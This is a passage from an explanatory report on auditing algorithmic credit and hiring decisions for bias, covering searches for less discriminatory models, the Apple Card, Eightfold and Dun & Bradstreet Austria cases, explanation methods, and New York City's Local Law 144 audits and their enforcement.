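The monitor's stronger argument is that a reliably measured difference can still be too small to matter. Model 2 was practically as good as Upstart's model at predicting default alone, and Upstart usually does not update its model for an improvement of less than one point. But the 4.8-point difference exceeds that threshold, and a 3.6% fall in investors' profit is not obviously trivial. The profit estimate treats the current model's predictions as the truth, which favours that model, so the real loss may be smaller.

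The monitor warned that under a standard allowing no loss, lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative, because they have already optimised the current model on the measure used for the comparison. Testing would then risk becoming "window-dressing". Upstart says it offered its own alternative that could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not check this claim. Upstart adopted the 0.90 trigger and most other recommendations, though it planned to use its new debiasing method for disparities only when the ratio falls below 0.80. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without a decision on the tolerance, and the monitor drew no conclusions about whether Upstart had complied with the law.

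### Gains that vanish on new data

If a developer trains 100 models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap is partly due to chance and will usually be larger among the next applicants. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid and approves every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but no lender could use it. A flexible enough model can come close to this by memorising records. Good results on existing data are therefore not enough to make a model a valid alternative.

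One proposed definition requires that an alternative be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the current model and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to consider, for example, whether the alternative is much more complex than the original and so more likely to have memorised the data. The definition sensibly shifts attention to future applicants, but it does not settle how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. If accuracy is measured by the default rate, the alternative with a 5.05% default rate fails the definition, although a lender with a 5% tolerance would accept it.

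Suppose two models look identical during development, the firm picks one, and later data show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Those data can help the firm decide which model to use from now on, but they do not show that it chose badly.

Laufer and colleagues tested whether models chosen for a smaller gap between groups keep that advantage on new data. They repeatedly drew 100 retrained models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, the chosen models' gaps were 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's. The chosen random forests, which combine many decision trees, were also slightly more useful than average, while the chosen logistic regressions were less useful.

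On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was small to begin with, the search did not reduce it significantly. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the new data only about 1% of the time, the same rate as picking one of the 100 models at random. The objection therefore holds for small datasets but not for all searches. A developer can answer it by keeping back some data, testing the chosen model on them once, and reporting that result instead of the one from the search.

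### When a search can stop

Critics in the lending industry object that a search could go on for ever, because the next model might always be better. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows the full distribution of its applicants. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. But they also showed that such a firm could efficiently get very close to the best possible result, so the difficulty is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

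Hays and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, give a rule for stopping. The developer decides what a smaller gap is worth and divides the cost of training one more model by that value. The result, γ, is the smallest expected improvement worth paying for. After *t* models (for *t* above 1), if the smallest gap so far is *u*, the expected improvement from one more model is at most

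$$u \times \left[1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right]$$

The bracketed term is an upper bound on the chance that the next model beats the current best, and *u* is the largest possible improvement, since a gap cannot fall below zero. The developer stops when the product of the two drops below γ. With probability 1 − δ the bound holds at every step, so the developer can check it after each model without weakening the guarantee.

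If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points and δ = 5%, the expected improvement from the next model is at most 1.1 points after 61 models and at most 0.1 after 1,001. This limit is cautious because it allows for the next better model having no gap at all. In the team's experiments, the actual expected improvement had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so expense would not have justified stopping early, though models built on millions of credit files cost far more.

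This is a good reply to the objection that the search never ends, but it covers only one way of generating models. A lender could retrain the same model 1,000 times, obtain the guarantee, and never try removing the input that causes most of the gap. With finite test data, the guarantee also requires an assumption about how measured gaps relate to true ones. The developer still has to choose γ, which means deciding how much a smaller disparity is worth.

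### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

A person who sues usually has to look for an alternative without the deployer's data or computing power. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating what a larger search would find. The claimant would need some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data its developer used. The method then works as follows:

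1. Train a set of small models, as few as seven, with different weights on a fairness term.
2. Plot each model's prediction error against its gap in selection rates, and trace the lowest error achieved at each gap.
3. Fit a formula for that curve, and use it to predict where the curve would lie for a model as large as the deployer's.

If the deployer's model lies well above the predicted curve, a model with the same error and a smaller gap should exist. The claimant doesn't need to see the deployer's model or train a large one, which avoids much of the dispute over trade secrets.

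The evidence for the method is still thin because the experiments used synthetic data, although the formula still worked when the data broke some of its assumptions. A more serious problem for lending is that the derivation lets the model use the protected trait as an input and assumes that the other inputs are unrelated to it. The law bars lenders from using race, and inputs such as income do differ between racial groups, so the curve could show an improvement that no lawful model can achieve. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court might not accept the estimate as proof, but suggest that it could support a new request for the data and model access that the court had refused at first.

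## Using audit evidence to contest one decision

An audit compares groups, but a person who contests a decision usually wants one result changed, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. Group statistics can support a challenge without showing that the applicant would have succeeded under a fair process. Likewise, an audit that finds no bias is weak evidence that a particular refusal was right.

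### From a group gap to one applicant

Bommasani and colleagues counted 39,986 Black applications to the 82 pymetrics positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Equal recommendation rates would have added 11,513 recommendations, equal to 29% of those applications. A rejected applicant's chance of gaining a recommendation would have been higher than 29%, because only rejected applications could gain one.

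How much higher depends on how many the models rejected. If they recommended 40% of the 39,986, the missing recommendations equal 48% of the rejections, and if they recommended 45%, they equal 52%. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so on this arithmetic alone every rejected applicant would lose at 48% and win at 52%, even though neither figure contains any information about a particular applicant.

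The average also covers applicants with very different chances. Someone who scored 0.49, just below the usual cut-off of 0.5, probably had a much better chance than someone who scored 0.05. And 11,513 is a net figure, so a corrected model might recommend 20,000 of the rejected applications and reject 8,487 that the original had recommended. A recommendation also only kept an applicant under consideration for the job.

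US courts have partly adapted to this problem. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once plaintiffs prove a pattern of intentional discrimination, courts presume that the employer rejected each affected applicant for that reason, and the employer has to prove otherwise. When there were too few jobs for all the qualified applicants and nobody can tell who would have been hired, some courts have divided the lost pay among them all. Group figures suit that remedy well because it requires an estimate of how many jobs the group lost, not who lost them.

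Conversely, an audit that finds no bias does not show that every decision was right. If a lender approves 60% of each group but refuses one applicant because it put a stranger's default in their file, the audit can correctly report equal approval rates even though the refusal was wrong. The applicant needs their own file to prove the error, just as a person on probation could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas by recalculating one score.

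### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and she had the better credit score. Other customers reported similar differences, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry.

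The department's report, published in March 2021, used both kinds of evidence. Its staff analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. They also interviewed people who had complained and asked the bank to explain those decisions. The bank cited factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who share their money may still have different credit histories, for example if only one is named on the mortgage. The department found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the bank's and Apple's customer service and lack of transparency.

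The complaints justified an investigation but were poor evidence about women in general, because couples with equal limits had no reason to post about them. The statistics were much better evidence about the average but could not have resolved any one complaint. If the bank had set the wrong limit for 1% of the men and 1% of the women, about 4,000 applicants would have had a valid complaint, yet the comparison would have shown no gap. Checking the individual files was therefore necessary even though the group result was reassuring.

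### What a person needs

To contest a decision, people first have to know that a system scored them, and the applicants in Mobley v. Workday often cannot tell. They then need to see the inputs, learn the main reasons for the decision, correct wrong data and reach a reviewer who can change the result. Someone who learns the reasons but cannot reach a reviewer may be able to do little except apply again.

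| | Credit, US federal law | Hiring, US federal law | Fully automated decisions, EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The credit report and any credit score from it that the lender used | Only a consumer report, if the employer used one | The personal data used |
| Main reasons | Yes | No general right | Yes, with an explanation of how the system used the data |
| Correcting data | Errors in the credit report | Errors in a consumer report | Yes |
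| Human reviewer | No general right | No general right | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent |

Regulation B requires a US lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender may not just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. But the regulation's official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, and the applicant learns what to check but not how far they fell short. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute errors in it, though the lender does not have to reconsider the application afterwards.

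CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew two circulars containing the federal guidance on applying these rules to complex models. In the first, issued in 2022, the Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In the second, issued in 2023, it added that they could not just pick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

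The withdrawal did not change the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) observes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the Bureau withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning the content of any of them. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a creditor still cannot justify breaking the rules on the grounds that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". Borrowers' lawyers can still use the reasoning in the withdrawn documents, according to NCLC (2025), but they can no longer present it as the Bureau's current guidance.

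### The Eightfold lawsuit

Job applicants in the United States have no general federal right to be told why they were rejected. But under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report, such as a credit report or background check, must first give them a copy. The applicant can dispute errors with the company that compiled the report.

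Two job seekers are trying to extend this right to AI scores. They sued Eightfold AI, a vendor of recruiting software, on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that applicants cannot see or correct the outside data. The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs do not claim the algorithm is biased. They therefore need no data on race or sex and no comparison of selection rates.

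The case is now in federal court in northern California (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company supplies software that employers use to analyse information provided by applicants, and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). On 1 October, Mills still described the question as open (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

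Much may depend on how Eightfold uses outside data. If it adds facts about applicants that they never supplied, its product closely resembles a background check. The comparison is weaker if Eightfold uses other people's profiles only to train the model, because the applicant's file then contains no outside information to correct. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB wrote that collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to bring a vendor under the act. The plaintiffs cite the circular, but the CFPB withdrew it eight months before they sued.

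Even a victory would give applicants only part of what they need. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date, but would find it much harder to dispute a prediction that they have a 2-out-of-5 chance of doing well.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

People in the EU have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law. These rights apply when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that a score is itself such a decision if the bureau's client relies heavily on it. A credit bureau therefore cannot avoid the rules just because a lender makes the final decision.

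The leading judgment on what a person can learn about a score is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile-phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Yet the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her indicated very good credit. The firm also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

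An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK had not received a proper explanation. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what information she should receive. This included her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different answers receive the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to disclose a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

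The Court of Justice instead required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If that court confirms that the result the company gave CK differs from the one that led to the refusal, the company must also explain why.

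Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide this in advance by such a rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and determines how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data.

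This division of work is sensible because CK needs an explanation she can understand and someone else needs enough detail to check it. The expert's list would have been more useful to the person checking than to CK. But the judgment only requires the authority or court to balance the interests, and does not expressly require it to recalculate the score. Unless someone recalculates it, CK has to trust a company whose earlier account did not match its own decision. The judgment also came more than five years after the Austrian ruling, and it left the Vienna court to decide what CK would receive.

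### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with secrecy differently in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the vendor treated the formula as a trade secret, and that the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him.

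The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record on which the score relied, and because the trial judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. Judges may consider COMPAS but may not let it determine the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the tool identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

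Checking the answers can reveal a wrong conviction date, but not a wrong weight or a formula built for the wrong population. A judge who reads the warning that the tool may overstate the risk of minority offenders still cannot tell whether it overstated this defendant's risk. The Wisconsin court could have ordered the vendor to show the formula to the judge and a defence expert under a protective order. That could have protected the trade secret while allowing them to test the score.

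The two courts applied different laws, since the GDPR does not govern criminal sentencing, and a human judge sentenced Loomis. But a human decision-maker protects against a faulty score only if they can notice the fault.

### Two ways to explain a refusal

Feature attribution divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have produced a different decision.

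Suppose a lender calculates

$$S = 500 + 2I - 2U + 5H$$

where *I* is annual income in thousands of dollars, *U* is the percentage of the person's card limit in use, and *H* is the length of their credit history in years. It approves scores of 500 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000, uses 70% of the limit and has a four-year history scores 460.

The average applicant earns $55,000, uses 40% of their card limit, has a 12-year credit history and scores 590. Compared with that person, the applicant loses 30 points for income, 60 for card use and 40 for credit history, which accounts for the full 130-point difference. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives the same answer for a simple formula like this one when the average applicant is the reference. For more complicated models, it averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

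One counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved the application if card use had been 50%. An income of $60,000 or a history of 12 years would also have been enough. The explanation about card use is probably the most useful to someone who wants to apply again, but a person who thinks the lender has the wrong income on file would learn more from the one about income.

### Why the reasons can differ

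The main reason that an attribution identifies depends on the reference. Suppose applicants who just pass earn $54,000 on average, use 65% of their limits and have five-year histories. The table compares the applicant with them and with the average applicant. In the last row, the lender uses another model, *S* = 400 + 4*I* − *U* + 5*H*, which also refuses the applicant, with a score of 510 against a cut-off of 550.

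| Points lost | Income | Card use | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, compared with the average applicant | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| First model, compared with applicants who just pass | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| Second model, compared with the average applicant | 60 | 30 | 40 |

Card use is the main reason in the first row, and income is the main reason in the other two. The commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons used here, so a lender with the first model could lawfully put either reason first. The two models could also be equally accurate if people with low incomes tend to use more of their card limits.

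Different methods can give different answers even for the same model and reference. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or uses more than half of their card limit, and an applicant has done both. Changing either fact alone would not alter the decision, so testing one input at a time would show no effect from either. SHAP, using someone who has done neither as the reference, would split the responsibility equally between the two facts. A counterfactual explanation would be that both facts must change for the applicant to be approved. None of these answers is false, but a lender that can choose the method can pick the least embarrassing answer. Applicants should be able to find out which method and reference the lender used.

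Equally accurate models can give the same applicant different decisions, as well as different reasons. Comparing those decisions connects an audit to one person better than the group gap does. If an auditor has found a less discriminatory model that predicts about as well, the deployer can run the rejected applicant's file through it. An acceptance is evidence that the choice of model affected that applicant's outcome. But another alternative with the same accuracy and the same gap might reject them, so one favourable result proves little. Reporting how many suitable alternatives accepted the applicant, say 95 of 100 or only 50, would be more informative.

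### Auditing every decision for bias

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing each decision separately. The auditor scores a candidate, replaces the candidate's protected traits and close proxies for them with the values of the favoured group, and scores the candidate again. If *s* is the score, *x* the original file and *x′* the altered one, the shift is

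$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x')$$

The auditor flags the decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off. This is a matched-application test on a real person's file. If the deployed system rejects someone but would accept them with only their recorded race changed, that person has much stronger evidence of disparate treatment than any group gap could provide.

Barach tested the method on two public datasets, using models trained for the purpose. One is ProPublica's COMPAS data, and the other contains census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. In the census test, changing the traits altered 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that became acceptances. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of those rejections, while choosing people for review because they belonged to a disadvantaged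 group would find 6%.

That comparison shows less than it appears to, because the test defines a biased decision as one that changes when the auditor runs the test. The results therefore measure the method's consistency with its own definition. The ranking is also unnecessary, because the two scores already identify every rejection that meets this definition, and a reviewer could find them all by reading 0.9% of the decisions.

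The census results also fit the method's description poorly. Giving everyone the favoured traits should raise scores or leave them unchanged, but most of the altered decisions went from acceptance to rejection. This is probably because Barach labelled being 40 or over a disadvantage, as US employment law would suggest, while older people in the census data tend to earn more. The model would then have given higher scores for the trait that the audit treated as a disadvantage. An auditor has to check which value of a trait raises the score before calling a change in the score a penalty.

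The method's reasons can also be inaccurate. In Barach's worked example, a rejected woman's score would have risen by about 38 points, from 28.1 to 66.3, with the favoured traits. The itemised reasons account for only 21.5 of those points (9.8 for sex, 7.2 for age and 4.5 for race). Barach calculates the shift from the model but takes the reasons from a simpler linear approximation of it. The candidate could rely on the finding that the decision changed, but not on the points assigned to each trait.

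The method's main limitation is that it detects only the influence of the traits and proxies the auditor chooses to alter. Reversing every flagged decision in the census test raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8, because inputs such as working hours also differ between men and women. Barach's models used sex, race and age directly, but pymetrics scored applicants on games, so changing only an applicant's recorded race would produce no shift.

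## Audits required by law: New York City hiring and US lending

Most of the audits described so far took place because a vendor agreed to one, a regulator decided to investigate, or researchers found a way to test the system without the company's cooperation. In two areas, US law has made bias testing routine. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly audits of some hiring software, but these are often uninformative. Lenders have tested their models for much longer because federal examiners came to check. Their tests go further than New York's audits, but hardly anyone outside the lenders can read them.

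### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines this audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement even if a vendor built the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A vendor may, however, arrange an audit for its clients. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors, so companies choose their own.

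If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer then publishes the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose race or sex is unknown, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use.

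The median is a poor cut-off because few employers advance half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 200 White and 200 Black applicants, and 104 White and 96 Black applicants score above the median. The scoring rates are 52% and 48%, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 40, of whom 28 are White and 12 are Black, the selection rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43. The employer can comply with the law by publishing only the first ratio.

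The law also leaves out age and disability, and it does not require a significance test, evidence that the scores predict job performance, or a search for a less discriminatory alternative. An audit that meets only the minimum therefore supports just the weakest of the five claims, that outcomes differ. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 may keep using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

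The auditor normally has to use records from the tool's real use. These can come from several employers and different kinds of job, and pooling them can hide gaps in individual jobs. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on pooled data if it contributed some of its own, and the rules set no minimum share. If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any requirements for test data.

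Auditors in New York City may not infer race or sex from names and addresses, a stricter rule than lending regulators have applied. This avoids the errors of BISG but excludes from the results anyone who did not report their race or sex.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors.

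An employer that gives 40% weight to the software's score and 30% each to a recruiter's rating and the applicant's past experience needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same software with weights of 30%, 35% and 35% does not. Few recruiters work with explicit weights, so in practice whether an audit is required depends on how the employer describes its own process. In the opening example, the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 400. That employer should need an audit because the recruiter chooses which applications to read by score alone. If the recruiter also skims the other 350, the employer can argue that a person made every decision.

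ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several companies set aside their audits after the department published the final definition, saying that humans were sufficiently involved. Some of them may well be right, but the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion.

### What a missing report means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They found 18 employers (5%) with audit reports and 13 (3%) with notices telling applicants about a tool.

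These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may use no automated tool, may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool, or may have posted the report where the students did not look. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have decided not to publish its audit. Employers can send the notice by post or email, so a missing notice on a website is even weaker evidence of a violation. Outsiders cannot tell which of these employers are breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

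The law may have reduced the use of hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had shied away from them although the city had not yet punished anyone. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because recruiters who read applications without software can also discriminate, and nobody has to audit them.

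An employer with a poor audit result has a reason to keep it private. Penalties under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and applicants cannot sue an employer under that law. A discrimination lawsuit under other laws can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

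### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In an earlier count that Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. These figures are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. If each audit reports 20 ratios and each ratio has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits will contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially if it comes from a small group.

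Of the audits, 54% reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the denominator is always the rate for the most selected group. Most of these cases arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law requires the date the employer first used the tool, but 86% of audits omitted it, and 62% did not identify the job.

Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more people with unknown than with known traits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If *n* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and the traits of *x* other applicants are unknown, the group's true rate lies between

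$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.91, and 40 other applicants did not state their race. The Black selection rate could be from 36% to 64%. If the White rate stays at 55%, the ratio is between 0.65 and 1.17.

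By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the team assumed that they had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. An employer can narrow the range further because it knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the city does not require it to publish. If the tool selected 22 of the 40, at most 18 could be rejected Black applicants, so the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.77.

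Three-quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. Some of the audits that used test data showed nothing about how the tool treats real people. In one, the scores of the "applicants" came from a random-number generator, and in another every group had the same selection rate.

Even when an audit used real records, readers often could not tell which company they came from. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on software from the vendor HireVue that appeared to contain some identical results, probably because they drew on the same analysis. The law allows this, but an applicant who reads Pfizer's report cannot tell how much of it describes Pfizer. The team also had trouble following tools over time. It found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some companies had replaced the old audit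 with the new one.

Some companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the traits of most applicants were unknown. The team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had found one problem among 32 companies that had published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

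Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, conducts such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One company can commit several violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies. All 32 had published an audit, so the count excludes employers that published none.

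The department relied on complaints, and it received few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and most never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new money when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number is poor evidence of compliance because applicants usually learn about a tool from the notice, so an employer that breaks the law by sending no notice also makes a complaint less likely.

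*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department has this power and rarely uses it. The Comptroller's reading is more plausible, since the department itself said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including checks that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller had found.

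The city's approach has since changed, at least in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but much of its warning concerns prices and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

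### How lenders test their models

Audits in lending are more extensive than those of hiring in New York City, but lenders have no duty to publish them. Black and colleagues interviewed people across the industry and give the first detailed account of this testing. Lenders first sort their models by risk, and they usually review most closely the models used to decide who gets a loan or at what price.

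Staff then remove protected traits from the inputs and ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection with repaying a loan. They also measure how closely each one correlates with race or another protected trait. Some lenders keep a red list of inputs that modellers may not use, a yellow list of those they must examine further, and a green list of those they may use freely. Like the Upstart monitor's check, this review can miss proxies formed by combinations of inputs.

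For high-risk models, lenders also compare outcomes using impact ratios, differences in approval rates, and the standardised mean difference (the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores). One lender instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and treats the model as low-risk if the two rates agree. This test has the same weakness as calibration, since a lender can pass it while refusing people who would have repaid.

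If a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for an alternative. Most of those interviewed described removing one input at a time, but a few lenders compare thousands of models and accept a 1% or 2% loss of performance. Others accept no loss, and one interviewee had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Yet some lenders tolerate a 2.5% or 5% drop in performance as a model ages.

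The business side of the lender makes the decision, and the fair-lending team can only advise. Some lenders do not let the people who build a model see the results of the bias test, for fear that they will use race in the model. The modellers learn that they have to change the model, but not what is wrong with it. One lender gives modellers a program that estimates disparities without showing them anyone's race, and limits how often they can run it so that they cannot work out the racial data by trial and error.

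Practice varies partly because regulators never specified a test or an acceptable loss of performance, so lenders could try better methods or do little. One lender often skips statistical testing when a model uses ordinary credit data, because its staff are not sure what they would change. Practice converged where regulators gave guidance. For example, the CFPB's paper on BISG gave lenders an accepted way to estimate race. Lenders also tended to test only for race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other traits.

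### Why examinations drove the work

An examiner can inspect a lender's records and models even if nobody has complained, whereas the EEOC almost always waits for a worker or applicant to come forward. If an examiner finds a weakness, the lender has to deal with it or risk formal enforcement. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said this supervision mattered more than lawsuits. One lawyer explained that "we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that the lender documented its search for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam.

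Because of this incentive, lenders also often write a memo before launching a model with a disparity. The memo lists the inputs, the test results, any alternatives the lender found and why it rejected them. It can record a serious search for alternatives, but several interviewees described memos that merely defended a decision the lender had already made.

The study reports what people at lenders say they do and why, but it does not measure whether discrimination fell. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, interviewed no one from smaller lenders, and acknowledge that participants may have described their work too favourably. To measure the effect of examinations, researchers would need to compare approval gaps at examined lenders with those at similar unexamined lenders, or compare gaps at the same lenders before and after examinations began.

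### What the federal retreat changed

The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Before issuing that rule, the Bureau announced in a memo that it would not examine lenders for bias "based solely on statistical evidence". Disparate-impact reviews rely mainly on such evidence, so the memo alone removed much of the pressure to test, without a change in the statute.

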